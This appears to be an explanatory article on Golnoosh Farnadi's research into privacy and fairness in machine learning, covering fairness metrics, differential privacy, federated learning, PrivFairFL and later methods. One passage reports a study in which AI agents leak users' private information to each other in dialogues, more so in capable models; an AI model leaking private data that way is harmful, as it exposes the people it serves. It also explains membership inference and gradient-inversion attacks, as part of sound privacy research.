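# Golnoosh Farnadi on privacy, fairness and the other goals of trustworthy AI

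## What are privacy and fairness in machine learning, and why does Farnadi study them together?

Privacy-preserving machine learning is the study of how to train models on personal data without exposing the people the data describe. Algorithmic fairness is the study of how to keep models from treating people worse because of their gender, ethnicity or similar characteristics. Golnoosh Farnadi, a computer scientist in Montreal, works on both, and in much of her research she studies how engineers' attempts to secure one affect the other.

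Farnadi is an assistant professor at McGill University and a core member of the Quebec AI institute Mila. Her Mila profile, *Golnoosh Farnadi*, also lists an adjunct post at the Université de Montréal, a Canada CIFAR AI Chair and a visiting post at Google. She founded the EQUAL lab, a McGill and Mila group that works on fairness and responsible AI. Her doctorate, finished in 2017 at KU Leuven and Ghent University, was on software that inferred personality traits from what people wrote, liked and uploaded on Facebook. The software could mistake outgoing people for shy ones because they seldom posted. Then companies began asking for such tools to automate hiring. In McCabe's (2025) McGill News article, *An ecosystem for AI collaboration*, Farnadi called this period "a turning point in my career" because she saw that her tools could affect people's lives. The article introduced her as co-director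 of the McGill Collaborative for AI and Society, but McGill University's *McCAIS Co-Directors* now names Samira Rahimi and Elsa Vasseur in that role and places Farnadi in the wider leadership group.

### Measuring fairness

To measure fairness between groups, a researcher first picks a sensitive attribute, the personal characteristic that defines the groups. Group fairness then requires some statistic of the model's decisions to be equal or nearly equal across the groups. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, a tutorial at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Farnadi, Liao and Creager (2022) used loan applications to introduce three such statistics. A hypothetical bank with 200 applicants shows how they differ.

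| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and the model approves | 48 | 32 |
| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Would default, and the model approves | 8 | 6 |
| All approvals | 56 | 38 |

Demographic parity requires equal approval rates. The model approves 56% of men and 38% of women, so it misses parity by 18 percentage points. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, meaning that among applicants who would repay, the model approves the same share of men and women. It approves 48 of 60 such men and 32 of 40 such women, which is 80% of each group, so the equal opportunity difference is zero and the model is fair by this measure. Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates too. The model fails this test because it approves 20% of the men who would default and 10% of the women who would.

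Suppose the bank fixes this by approving 12 of the women who would default instead of 6. Equalized odds now holds, but the approval rates are 56% and 44%. The 12-point gap is the difference in repayment rates (20 points) multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates (60 points). The gap disappears only if both groups repay equally often, or if the model approves applicants who would repay and applicants who would default at the same rate, which would make it useless. One of Farnadi's slides states that only one of the three measures can hold at a time. This is too strong, because equalized odds includes equal opportunity, and the fixed model satisfies both.

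A bank needs more than arithmetic to choose a measure. Someone has a reason to prefer demographic parity if they think past discrimination lowered women's repayment rate, or equalized odds if they take the rate at face value. Farnadi told Davidson (2021), in *Reducing discrimination and bias in AI*, that the field has many definitions of fairness because legal ideas of fairness are hard to turn into mathematics.

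Individual fairness compares individuals instead of groups, and requires that similar people have similar chances of each outcome. In the standard form, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave in 2012, the distance between the model's output distributions for any two people x and y may not exceed d(x, y), a measure of how different the two people are for the task at hand. Whether a model counts as fair therefore depends on the choice of d. In a 2023 profile, Mila's *Making AI fairer*, Farnadi called this choice highly contextual, since similarity between two job applicants has little to do with similarity between two patients. Group measures avoid that difficulty, but they treat all women as alike.

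### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) protects the people whose records go into a computation. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and a randomized procedure M that produces some output from a dataset. M satisfies DP with privacy budget ε (epsilon) if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S).

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. With ε = 0.1, one person's record can raise the probability of any output by at most about 11%. With ε = 1, it can multiply that probability by up to 2.7, and with ε = 8 by up to almost 3,000, which makes the formal guarantee very weak.

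The Laplace mechanism is the simplest way to meet the condition when the answer is a number, such as a count. The analyst works out the sensitivity Δ, the most that one record can change the true answer, and adds random noise from a Laplace distribution of scale Δ/ε. The density of this noise peaks at zero and falls by a factor of e with every Δ/ε of distance from zero. Since one record shifts the true answer by at most Δ, it changes the density at any output by a factor of at most e^ε, which is the inequality above.

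If the bank wants to publish how many women it approved, Δ is 1. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 3 at ε = 0.5 and about 14 at ε = 0.1. Noise at the higher level would badly distort a true count of 38 but be negligible in a count of 38,000. Both counts get the same amount of noise because it depends on how much one person can change the count, not on the size of that person's group.

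Two properties make DP practical for longer computations. The first is composition, which means that privacy losses add up. If an analyst publishes one statistic at ε = 0.5 and another about the same people at ε = 0.3, the total privacy loss is 0.8. The second is post-processing, which means that nobody can weaken the guarantee by working on a DP output without going back to the data. The bank can round its noisy count or use it in a forecast without further privacy loss.

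### Private training and federated learning

Ordinary training goes through the data in small batches, computes for each example the gradient (the direction in which to change the model's parameters to reduce the error), and takes a small step along the average. DP-SGD, which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, changes the middle of this loop:

1. Draw a random batch and compute a separate gradient for each example.
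2. Clip every gradient whose length exceeds a bound C by scaling it down to length C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise in proportion to C. Clipping makes this possible, because no example can now contribute more than C to the sum.
4. Divide by the batch size, update the model, and add the step's privacy loss to a running account.

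Training takes thousands of steps, and simply adding up the privacy loss from each one would give a total too large to be useful. Abadi and colleagues therefore devised the "moments accountant", which gives a tighter bound on the total loss. Gaussian noise gives a slightly weaker guarantee than Laplace noise, with a small constant δ added to the right-hand side of the inequality. The guarantee also applies to the finished model and all its predictions, because post-processing cannot weaken it.

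Federated learning (FL) addresses a different concern, the pooling of raw data in one place. A server sends the current model to its clients, which may be millions of phones ("cross-device") or a handful of hospitals or banks ("cross-silo"). Each client trains the model on its own data and returns only the change in the parameters. The server averages the changes, usually giving more weight to clients with more data, and sends out the new model for another round.

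Farnadi stated the limits of this bluntly in the tutorial: "FL/Split Learning are not private!" (Split learning is a relative of FL in which client and server each hold part of the network.) The updates are computed from the data and can reveal it. For example, if a client has a single record and takes one training step on a linear model with squared error, the gradient for each weight is the prediction error times the corresponding feature, up to a constant, and the gradient for the intercept is the error times the same constant. The server can recover the record exactly by dividing each weight's gradient by the intercept's. Updates from many records and many steps are harder to invert, but FL itself puts no bound on what they reveal.

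The finished model also leaks information about its training data. Neural networks memorize some of that data, and in a membership inference attack an outsider uses the model's behaviour to tell whether a given record was in the training set. Secure multiparty computation (MPC), in which several servers compute a result from data that none of them can read alone, can hide each client's update, but it does not limit what the result reveals. DP does, so a designer who worries about both the server and the model's later users needs some combination of these methods.

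### Aligned and contrastive goals

At the NeurIPS tutorial on 5 December 2022, Farnadi covered fairness and privacy, Elliot Creager of the University of Toronto covered robustness, and Q. Vera Liao of Microsoft Research covered explainability. Farnadi recruits students in the same four areas, according to the EQUAL Lab page. In *Position* (2024), a paper on "cascading disparity", Farnadi, Havaei and Rostamzadeh argued that failures in these areas have a common cause.

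Farnadi offered two views of how privacy and fairness relate. In the first, the goals are aligned. DP makes it hard to tell from an output whether a particular person took part, and fairness aims to even out the outputs that different people receive. The formal link comes from Dwork and colleagues, whose definition of individual fairness generalizes DP. Their condition becomes the DP inequality if the two people are replaced by two datasets, the distance between datasets is ε times the number of records in which they differ, and the distance between outputs is the largest log-ratio of their probabilities.

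The two definitions are similar in form, but a lender that satisfies DP can still be unfair. DP compares two training sets, while individual fairness compares two applicants under the same trained model. For example, a bank that rejects every woman by a fixed rule uses no training data, so its rule satisfies DP with ε = 0, the strongest privacy possible.

In the second view, the goals conflict. Farnadi cited experiments in which private training reduced accuracy more for minority groups than for others, and work by Hongyan Chang and Reza Shokri (2021) in which models trained to be fair leaked more about members of disadvantaged groups. The two views are compatible because the first is about individual fairness and the second is about gaps between groups. But most fairness rules that engineers apply are group rules, so the conflict matters more in practice than the similarity between the goals.

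Farnadi also asked whether fairness has guarantees like DP's under composition and post-processing. In general it does not, as Dwork and Christina Ilvento had shown for composition in 2018. For example, suppose two credit checks each pass half of the men and half of the women, and only people who pass both get a loan. If the same men pass both checks while the women's results are independent, 50% of men and 25% of women get loans, although each check satisfies demographic parity. Post-processing can also make a fair result unfair. If every woman scores 0.6, half the men score 0.4 and the other half score 0.8, the average scores are equal, but a cut-off at 0.7 admits half the men and no women. An engineer can therefore certify a pipeline's privacy part by part, but has to check its fairness at the end. Farnadi listed how privacy and fairness behave together under composition among the open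 problems.

### Farnadi's later statements

In the 2023 profile, Farnadi linked privacy and fairness to the industry's concentration. She said that ever larger models create "a monopoly structure leading to more biases" because they work for one community in particular. She hoped that less centralized work with local data would reduce bias and let smaller players contribute. Federated learning is an obvious technique for this, though a server that weights clients by the size of their data will still favour those with the most data. In 2025 she emphasized expertise, telling McCabe that responsible AI has often lacked in-depth knowledge of the fields in which people use the tools.

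Her most recent work applies the point about context to privacy. In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026), a position paper with Farnadi as last author, Ganesh, More and colleagues examine the privacy of what users type into chatbots. They reviewed 31 papers on the problem and found that more than three-quarters proposed methods meant to cover every use of a chatbot. All 11 public tools they examined were also meant to cover every use. They argue that no single method can offer strong protection, good answers, low cost, ease of use and a fit to every domain.

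DP is hard to apply here because language has no natural equivalent of "one record". Protecting a whole conversation takes so much noise that the answer becomes useless, while protecting single words lets the rest of the prompt reveal the private information. Ganesh and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about a medication. DP might replace its name with that of a similar drug, which would still point to the illness. This part of their argument is convincing. Their claim that a tool cannot be both easy to use and adaptable to every domain is weaker, because it assumes that users must supply the context themselves. They give only a short answer and a reference to other work in response to the objection that software could learn the context.

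*Loose Lips* (2026), which Mila's page also lists among Farnadi's publications, tests whether AI agents pass on private information when they talk to each other. Across 4,410 two-agent dialogues and seven open-weight models, the more capable models leaked more. Longer conversations increased leakage in only some models. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model leaked 15.8% of the time after one turn and 49.5% after six, while an 8-billion-parameter one stayed at about 24% under the same prompt.

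Both 2026 papers are about privacy alone. In Farnadi's work, privacy and fairness are most directly connected in the loan table. Computing an equal opportunity difference requires knowing which applicants are women, but a privacy-minded applicant, or a client in federated learning, would rather not share her gender.

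## Can a model be made fair to groups whose members stay hidden?

In cross-device federated learning (FL), no client can measure a gap between men and women on its own, because a phone that holds one woman's data has no men's data to compare it with. Measuring the gap requires combining the sensitive attributes of all the clients, but FL exists so that clients don't have to share that kind of data.

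*PrivFairFL* (2022), by Pentyala, Neophytou, Anderson Nascimento, Martine De Cock and Farnadi, proposed using cryptography to resolve the conflict between fairness and privacy. It compared twelve earlier methods for group-fair federated learning and found that most avoided the conflict. Some assumed that every client, like a bank, had data on both groups. Others let clients send fairness measures or model updates without full protection, which later work suggests is a real risk.

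### How fairness work leaks data

A fairness constraint can make a model leak more about its training data. Chang and Shokri tested this in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the preprint of the 2021 work that Farnadi cited in the tutorial. They ran membership inference attacks on models trained with and without such a constraint. Their attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is low, with a separate cut-off for each combination of group and label. Random guessing would be right half the time. On a law school dataset with race as the sensitive attribute, an equalized odds constraint raised the attacker's accuracy from 71.1% to 81.8% for the subgroup that the unconstrained model predicted worst.

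Chang and Shokri attribute this to memorization, and their accuracy figures support this explanation. The constraint raised the model's accuracy on that subgroup's training records from 43.4% to 54.3%, but accuracy on new records rose only from 10.8% to 11.8%. Most of the improvement therefore did not extend to people outside the training set.

Their name for this subgroup, "unprivileged", is easy to misread, because the subgroup consists of people with the unfavourable label in the *larger* racial group. It makes up 2.7% of the data. For people with the same label in the smaller racial group, the attacker's accuracy rose only from 72.6% to 74.5%. The risk also depends on the fairness method. On synthetic data, a constraint on equal opportunity alone left the worst-predicted subgroup's risk almost unchanged. Adjusting the decisions of a finished model lowered that risk from 63.9% to 55%,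 but mostly by making the model worse for another subgroup.

A newer audit suggests that the general claim that fairness reduces privacy is too strong. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, tested five fairness methods on six real datasets and a synthetic one. The training method that Chang and Shokri used gave the largest reductions in privacy risk for random forests but did poorly on decision trees and neural networks. No method lowered the risk in every case, and the smallest subgroups were consistently the most exposed. Suleymanov and colleagues explain this with an approximation in which one record's influence on the model's predictions for its group is inversely proportional to the group's size, so a record has ten times as much influence in a group of 50 as in a group of 500.

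Fairness measures can also leak information, as Bendoukha, Demirag and colleagues showed in *Towards Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Federated Learning Framework* (2025). A common form of membership inference uses "shadow models", which imitate the target and are trained on data the attacker knows. Bendoukha and colleagues also gave the attacker a fairness measure, the target's equal opportunity difference. The attacker then chooses how much bias to put in synthetic data so that the shadow models are about as unfair as the target. On a census income dataset, this raised the attack's accuracy from 50%, which is chance, to 63%. They describe the gain as "around 19%", which does not fit those figures. The attack is limited because their generator could make data fairer than the attacker's original data but not less fair.

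They also looked at FairFed, a 2021 method in which the server gives more weight to clients whose fairness measure is close to the global one. In a test with two clients weighted 0.9 and 0.1, the final model behaved almost the same on the second client's records as on records it had never seen, but noticeably differently on the first client's. A server that sees the fairness measures can therefore work out which clients are worth attacking.

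### How PrivFairFL counts people without seeing them

In PrivFairFL, each client splits its private numbers into shares and sends them to two or more servers, which compute on the shares by secure multiparty computation (MPC). In one of the three-server schemes, the client splits a value x into three random-looking numbers that add up to x modulo a very large number. Server 1 gets the first and second, server 2 the second and third, and server 3 the third and first. If the modulus were 100, for example, a client might split a 1 for "female" into 37, 85 and 79, which add up to 201, or 1 modulo 100. Server 1 gets 37 and 85, which reveal nothing about the value because the third number could be anything. Any two servers could recover the value by pooling their shares, so the scheme protects privacy only if they do not collude.

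The servers can add hidden values by adding their shares, and can multiply them by exchanging some messages. To count the women's positive examples, they multiply each client's hidden group indicator (1 for a woman, 0 otherwise) by its hidden number of positive examples, and add up the products. An ordinary program would instead branch on whether the client is a woman, but an observer could then learn the client's group from which branch ran.

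The resulting count could still reveal something about a person, so the servers add Laplace noise before they publish anything derived from it. They generate the noise in shares too, so that no server knows it and can subtract it. Each server contributes random bits, which together form a hidden number u between −0.5 and 0.5. The servers then compute −b × sgn(u) × ln(1 − 2|u|), which has a Laplace distribution of scale b.

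The usual alternative is local DP, in which each client adds noise to its own numbers before sending them. If 109 clients each add noise to a count at ε = 1, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 15, compared with 1.4 when noise is added once inside MPC.

### Correcting the model before or after training

PrivFairFL has two versions. The first reweighs the training examples before training starts. The servers count the examples C for each combination of group and label, add noise, and give every example in that combination the weight

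W = N / (4 × C),

where N is the sum of the four noisy counts. Suppose that 1,000 examples split as follows. The last two columns show what happens if noise makes that row's count wrong by 10.

| | Count | Weight | Count 10 too low | Count 10 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, positive | 600 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Men, negative | 200 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Women, positive | 50 | 5.00 | 6.19 | 4.21 |
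| Women, negative | 150 | 1.67 | 1.77 | 1.58 |

Each combination now has a total weight of 250, so the model trains as if the data had equal numbers of men and women, with half of each group labelled positive. The same error of 10 changes the weight of the smallest combination by 16% to 24% and that of the largest by less than 1%. The chance of an error that large in any one count is about 1 in 22,000 at ε = 1 and 37% at ε = 0.1.

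The second version doesn't change training, but gives each group its own decision threshold afterwards. Each client runs the finished model on its training examples and sends shares of the predicted probabilities, the true labels and its group. For each of 1,001 thresholds from 0.000 to 1.000, the servers count the true and false positives and negatives in both groups, add noise, and compute the true and false positive rates. One server then uses these noisy rates to pick the best threshold for each group and sends both thresholds to the clients.

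### What the tests found

Pentyala and colleagues tested both versions on two small datasets. In ADS, 109 people each rated 300 advertisements, and in the ML-1M sample, 75 people rated films. They predicted whether a person would rate an item above 3 out of 5. The table shows averages over three random seeds at ε = 1. "DI" is their disparate-impact score, the higher group's true positive rate divided by the lower group's, minus 1. (Disparate impact more often compares approval rates.) "EO" is the equal opportunity difference. A score of zero is perfectly fair on both measures.

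| | ADS accuracy | ADS DI | ADS EO | ML-1M accuracy | ML-1M DI | ML-1M EO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FL alone | 85.04% | 1.654 | 0.089 | 59.04% | 0.096 | 0.081 |
| FL with DP-SGD | 85.21% | 6.606 | 0.070 | 58.30% | 0.027 | 0.026 |
| Reweighing with local DP | 83.52% | 0.260 | 0.036 | 58.47% | 0.045 | 0.042 |
| PrivFairFL, reweighing | 83.57% | 0.122 | 0.018 | 58.52% | 0.045 | 0.042 |
| PrivFairFL, thresholds | 85.17% | 0.572 | 0.008 | 58.46% | 0.006 | 0.006 |

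On ADS, DP-SGD alone quadrupled the disparate-impact score but narrowed the equal opportunity difference. Both measures come from the same two true positive rates, so dividing the difference by the score gives the lower rate. The published figures are averages, so this calculation is rough, but it suggests that the rates were about 5% and 14% under plain FL and 1% and 8% with DP-SGD.

By the same arithmetic, reweighing seems to have raised the rates to about 15% and 17%. Both groups gained, though accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. The thresholds helped users much less. They seem to have left the rates at about 1% and 2%, so the model was nearly fair because it recognized almost none of the advertisements that users liked. Its accuracy was 85%, but a model that always predicted a dislike would have scored about the same.

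ML-1M has the opposite problem. About 58% of the ratings were positive, and the models' accuracy was between 58% and 59%. The true positive rates with DP-SGD work out to about 96% and 99%, so the model predicted a like for nearly every film that users liked, and its accuracy suggests it did so for most of the others too. That is probably why DP-SGD alone looked fairer than plain FL here. Reweighing did no better than the local-DP baseline and somewhat worse than no correction. I give this dataset little weight as evidence for or against PrivFairFL.

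Reweighing took 0.02 to 3.55 seconds across all security settings, and under a second in a simulation with hundreds of thousands of clients. Choosing thresholds is much slower because the servers have to compare every example with every threshold, which for ADS means about 26 million comparisons under encryption. This took 2.2 hours with three servers that follow the protocol, and almost 14 days with two servers when either might deviate from it. Pentyala and colleagues consider even the longer time acceptable for a step that happens once after training, and expect large time savings if the servers do part of the work in advance.

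### How much the guarantee covers

Pentyala and colleagues claim "complete and formal privacy guarantees". The MPC part is sound as long as the servers meet the scheme's assumptions, and it hides each client's group from them. The DP part, which limits what outsiders can infer from the published results, is much weaker than it sounds.

According to a footnote, the guarantee covers one training example of one client. On ADS, each client has 240 training examples, all with the same group. Under DP, the budget for a set of records is the budget per record times the number of records, so at ε = 1 a whole client gets ε = 240, which is effectively no guarantee. An attacker who saw the counts and knew everyone else's data could easily tell whether a particular woman had taken part. The attacker here sees only the weights, but DP protection is not supposed to depend on that.

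To protect a whole client at ε = 1, the servers would need at least 240 times as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 340 per count. That much noise would hardly matter in a federation of 100,000 phones, but with 109 clients it could badly distort the weights of small groups. The researchers found almost no loss of accuracy or fairness for any ε from 0.25 to 50, which is unsurprising because their noise hides only one example among thousands.

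Every example enters the counts at all 1,001 thresholds, but the protocol adds noise of scale 1/ε at each one as if it were the only one. By simple composition, the total privacy loss is 1,001 × ε. Tighter accounting would lower this, but at ε = 1 the total would still be in the hundreds. Pentyala and colleagues do not calculate this total. Private training has its own privacy budget, and they give no combined figure for training and bias correction.

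They acknowledge that their framework does not suit every notion of fairness or every application, and that someone could use it to equalize results across groups that should not be distinguished in the first place. They also note that the corrected model may still be unsafe, insecure or hard to explain. They planned to add corrections during training and to study individual fairness.

### Later methods

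*Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (Xue and Yu, 2026) describes a much better way to search for thresholds. Its algorithm, FDP-Fair, makes noisy estimates of each person's chance of a positive label and of each group's share of the population, π. It then looks for the smallest shift τ that brings the gap in approval rates within a chosen limit α. One group's threshold becomes 1/2 + τ/(2π) and the other's 1/2 − τ/(2π), each with its own π. With τ = 0.05 and groups of 30% and 70%, the thresholds are 0.58 and 0.46.

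To test many values of τ with little noise, each server sorts its records into narrow bins and arranges the bins in a binary tree, where each node holds the combined count of the two nodes below it. A record affects only one node per level. The number of people above any cut-off is the sum of a few nodes, so the servers can add noise to the nodes once and test as many cut-offs as the tree has bins. For PrivFairFL's 1,001 thresholds, a ten-level tree would be enough. At a total ε of 1, the noise in each count would have a standard deviation of at most about 45, compared with about 1,400 if the servers split the budget evenly over the thresholds.

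Xue and Yu also prove that, under their assumptions, there is a high probability that the gap exceeds α by at most a small amount, and that the fairness constraint adds no error if the best unconstrained classifier already meets the limit. When they split 7,200 simulated records among one to five servers, the error grew with the number of servers. Their tests on real data used only one server, so the evidence for the federated version comes from theory and simulation.

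FDP-Fair also protects individual records, but its intended users are institutions such as hospitals. If each patient has one record, protecting the record protects the patient. The hospital must still know each patient's group, and the theory assumes that all hospitals draw their patients from the same population. Xue and Yu suggest releasing only noisy versions of the sensitive attribute where privacy rules restrict its use.

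*FedPF* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) randomly changes some people's recorded group before the fairness correction uses it. With two groups and ε = 1, it keeps the true group 73% of the time. By its formula, a real gap of 20 percentage points then appears as about 9 points, and at ε = 0.1 as 1 point. An analyst who knows the rate of false entries can scale the gap back up, but this also magnifies the sampling error, so small gaps become hard to find without a lot of data. *FedPF* reports reductions in discrimination of up to 42.9% on three datasets. But it constrains the gap within each client's own data, which seems to rule out phones with a single user.

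Bendoukha and colleagues keep FairFed's approach but encrypt the fairness measures that their attack exploits. Clients encrypt both their updates and their fairness measures before sending them, and the server computes the weighted sum without decrypting them. To make this practical, the researchers replaced FairFed's exponential weighting with a simpler polynomial, and they report a computational overhead of 5%. A client still needs data on both groups to measure the gap between them.

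Other designers have not yet adopted such protection. *Fairis* (2026), a method for limiting the influence of clients that try to make a shared model unfair, still has clients send their fairness scores in plaintext. According to the paper, the scores reveal which clients are more biased than others but not the underlying group statistics. The paper leaves computing the weights under MPC to future work.

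## Does private training harm minority groups, and can the harm be reduced?

PrivFairFL corrects a model's unfairness, but private training can itself make a model less fair. DP-SGD often reduces accuracy more for small groups than for large ones, which researchers call the disparate impact of privacy. The mixed DP-SGD results in the PrivFairFL tests are weak evidence about this effect, because the models there were hardly more accurate than always guessing the same answer.

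### How clipping and noise favour the majority

Suppose a batch holds 90 majority examples and 10 minority examples. The model handles the majority fairly well, so each majority example has a gradient of length 1. It handles the minority badly, so each minority example has a gradient of length 4. For simplicity, assume all gradients within a group point the same way, and the noise in any direction has a standard deviation equal to the clipping bound C.

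| | No clipping or noise | C = 1 | C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's total pull | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Minority's total pull | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Minority's share | 31% | 10% | 31% |
| Noise relative to majority's pull | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Noise relative to minority's pull | 0% | 10% | 10% |

Clipping at 1 leaves the majority's gradients unchanged but cuts the minority's share of the update from 31% to 10%. The noise then obscures far more of the minority's contribution than of the majority's. A bound of 4 restores the minority's share, but the noise grows with the bound, so the majority's signal becomes four times as noisy. The choice of the bound C therefore partly determines which group loses more accuracy to privacy. Tuning C for the best average accuracy will tend to favour the majority.

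### The first experiments

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov demonstrated the effect in neural networks. In their cleanest test, they cut the number of 8s in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, from 5,851 to 500, kept about 6,000 of each other digit, and trained a small network with and without DP-SGD.

Without privacy, the network recognized 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, it recognized 77% of the 8s and 98% of the 2s. Clipping alone or noise alone lowered accuracy on the 8s only to 93%, so most of the harm came from combining them. A batch of 256 contained about 28 examples of a full-size class but only two or three 8s. After clipping, those 8s could add at most 2 or 3 to the sum of the gradients, while the noise was 0.8 in every direction. Without clipping, the gradients for the 8s were large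 enough to outweigh the noise.

Training for longer did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but used more of the privacy budget. With only 50 examples of the digit, the network could not learn it at any ε below 10.

The effect also appeared in more realistic tasks. In a gender classification test with 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. It also harmed sentiment analysis more for tweets in African-American English than for those in Standard American English. However, the researchers made the tweet test less realistic by adding an emoji marking the sentiment and dialect to 90% of the tweets, so the difference may reflect a failure to learn a rare emoji more than a failure to learn the dialect.

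Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's federated test, on posts by 80,000 Reddit users, gave a less regular pattern. Private training reduced next-word accuracy for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, made little difference for users with large vocabularies, and improved it for users with very small ones. This only partly supports their summary that users with bigger vocabularies lose more accuracy.

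### What the impossibility theorem covers

In the same year, Rachel Cummings and colleagues published a theoretical result about privacy and fairness. As *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) states it, no classifier can satisfy both (ε, 0)-DP and exact equal opportunity while being more accurate than a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer. People sometimes cite this result as proof that privacy and fairness cannot coexist, but its scope is narrower.

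The loan example from the start shows why. Among applicants who would repay, the bank's model approves 80% of the men and 80% of the women (32 of 40). If we replace one of the approved women with a woman who would also repay but whom the model rejects, the women's approval rate falls to 31 of 40, or 77.5%, and the model no longer satisfies equal opportunity exactly.

A training algorithm that outputs only exactly fair models must give this model a probability of zero on the new dataset. But under DP with δ = 0, changing one record cannot reduce a positive probability to zero. *Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems* (2020) attributes the negative result to this conflict. A chain of single-record changes connects any two datasets of the same size, so the algorithm can output only models that are fair on every dataset, such as a constant classifier.

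Later work extended the result. According to *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021), Sushant Agarwal noted an apparent error in the original proof but proved the claim for any data distribution. Agarwal also proved it for the case where the equal opportunity difference must stay within a fixed limit instead of being exactly zero. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (2022) describes a version that covers demographic parity and equalized odds.

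These theorems apply only when fairness must hold with certainty, so engineers still have many options. *Fair Inputs and Fair Outputs* (2020) notes that Cummings and colleagues themselves gave a private algorithm that is approximately fair with high probability. DP-SGD also falls outside the theorem because its privacy guarantee includes a small δ. Some of the difficulty is unrelated to privacy. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* proves that for certain distributions, exact equal opportunity alone limits a classifier to trivial accuracy.

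The theorem does not explain the MNIST result either. It holds for two groups of equal size and is about differences in true positive rates. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov measured accuracy and found that it fell most for rare and difficult examples.

### Exposed without privacy, less accurate with it

People in small groups face a dilemma. Without DP, a model is more likely to memorize their records. Suleymanov and colleagues found the smallest subgroups consistently the most exposed to membership inference, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cite earlier work by Yaghini and colleagues in which attacks hit underrepresented groups hardest. With DP, the same groups may get a less accurate model. (Farnadi, Havaei and Rostamzadeh include memorization among the eight disparities in their position paper.)

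Both problems come from the influence of single records. In the batch above, a minority example moves the model four times as far as a majority example. This helps the model learn a rare pattern, but it also makes the example easier for an attacker to detect. Clipping at 1 removes the extra influence, which makes the pattern harder to learn and the example harder to detect.

The dilemma is less severe if the non-private model has only memorized its training records. That was largely the case in Chang and Shokri's law school test, so future applicants would lose very little if a private model lacked the improvement seen there. The loss matters more when the model could have learned something from the rare records that applies to other people in the group.

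Published statistics raise a similar problem. *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* cites an analysis of the US Census Bureau's DP method in which the reported population of Native American reservations with fewer than 5,000 people fell by 34% on average. Noise alone would raise counts as often as it lowered them, so a fall of this size probably came from later adjustments to the noisy counts. If so, the bureau could reduce the error without weakening privacy.

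### Changing how training treats each group

One remedy is to give groups different clipping bounds. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), by Depeng Xu, Wei Du and Xintao Wu, was an early attempt to remove the effect in centralized training, and later researchers also tried non-uniform bounds. Setting such bounds requires knowing each person's group, which may be hard for a US lender because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act restricts what data creditors collect.

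Farnadi's group took a different approach, which is to train separate models for clients with different kinds of data. Malekmohammadi, Taik and Farnadi (2024), in *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differential Privacy in Federated Learning through Robust Clustering*, assume that the server is untrusted, so each client clips its gradients and adds noise before sending anything. Their method, which they renamed R-DPCFL in a 2025 revision, has four steps:

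1. The server sends every client the same initial model. Each client trains it privately, using its whole dataset as a single batch, and returns the noisy update.
2. The server fits a Gaussian mixture to the updates. This treats them as points from several overlapping clouds and estimates the probability that each client belongs to each cloud.
3. For some rounds, the server assigns each client to a cluster at random according to those probabilities. A client that could belong to either of two clusters therefore contributes to both over time. Clients go back to ordinary batch sizes and train their cluster's model.
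4. Once the cluster models have become different enough, each client joins the cluster whose model has the lowest loss on its data.

The order matters because updates are comparable only if all clients started from the same model, which is true only in round one. Losses are a poor guide in round one because the cluster models are still identical, but they become useful as the models diverge.

### Why the first batch is so large

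The server must tell the clusters apart despite the noise. Lemma 4.1 in the paper approximates the variance of the noise in a client's update as

K × N × η² × p × c² × z² / b³,

where K is the number of passes through the client's N records, η is the learning rate, p the number of parameters, c the clipping bound, z the noise scale that the privacy budget requires, and b the batch size. Two of the three powers of b come from dividing the noise by the batch size in each step. The third comes from taking fewer steps, since one pass through the data takes N/b of them.

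For a client with 2,048 records, going from batches of 32 to a full batch makes b 64 times as large and reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of 512. But the client now takes one step per pass instead of 64, so its update shrinks about 64-fold, and so does the distance between clusters. That distance is therefore about 8 times as large relative to the noise. A full batch also requires a larger z, by a factor of up to 2.5 in the researchers' example, which would still leave a threefold improvement. Using full batches in only one round keeps the increase in z small.

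### What the clustering tests found

The tests used 21 clients in clusters of 3, 6, 6 and 6, with images from MNIST, FMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles). The researchers rotated each cluster's images by a different amount or, in a second CIFAR10 test, shifted each cluster's labels differently. The "minority" was the cluster of three clients, not a demographic group.

The table shows the minority's accuracy at ε = 5, with the majority's in brackets. The figures come from the 2024 version and are averages over three random seeds.

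| | MNIST, rotated | FMNIST, rotated | CIFAR10, rotated | CIFAR10, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 64.0% (81.2%) | 41.6% (65.9%) | 30.0% (34.2%) | 12.9% (18.2%) |
| Clustering by updates | 59.0% (79.2%) | 31.7% (58.8%) | 25.4% (32.5%) | 10.5% (19.5%) |
| Clustering by loss | 79.1% (91.3%) | 73.4% (73.4%) | 31.2% (36.6%) | 32.1% (33.6%) |
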